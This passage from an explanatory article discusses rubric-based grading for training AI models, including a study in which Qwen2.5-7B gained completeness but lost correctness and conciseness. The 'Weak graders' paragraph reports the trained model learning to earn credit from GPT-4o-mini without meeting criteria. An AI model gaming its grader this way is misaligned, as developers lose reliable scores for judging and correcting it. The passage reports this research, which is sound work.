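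Rubrics are also easy to revise. If the bank in the example decides that advice to sell assets is only a minor fault, the developer can change the weight and recalculate every score from the grader's existing decisions. A law firm could reorder Franzone and colleagues' list of priorities and derive new preference pairs from the same labels. Developers can't do this with human votes for an overall winner, because nobody recorded how the raters weighed each quality. But outsiders benefit only if the developer publishes the rubric.

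### What the rubric leaves out

Training an AI system on a rubric does not reward it for preserving qualities that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on rubrics for medical and science questions. With a strong grader on the medical questions, three frontier models using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges from the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

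On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers improved by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. But the study didn't test whether different weights would have prevented the declines.

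Weak graders make the problem worse. When GPT-4o-mini graded the medical answers, the trained model learned to earn credit without meeting the criteria. By the end of training, all three frontier models rejected 65% of the criteria for which GPT-4o-mini had newly given credit, up from 39% at the start. GPT-4o-mini often accepted answers that met only part of a criterion. To prevent this, PRBench requires each criterion to test only one thing, although one criterion in its sample task requires four steps.

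A stronger grader reduces these mistakes but can't score a quality that isn't in the rubric. It may also apply a criterion more strictly than people would apply the underlying rule, as Balagopalan and colleagues found when they computed violations from checklists.

The judges that preferred the original model were AI models, and they may all favor short answers more than patients or doctors do. Their agreement about the decline, like any agreement between models, could therefore reflect a shared bias.
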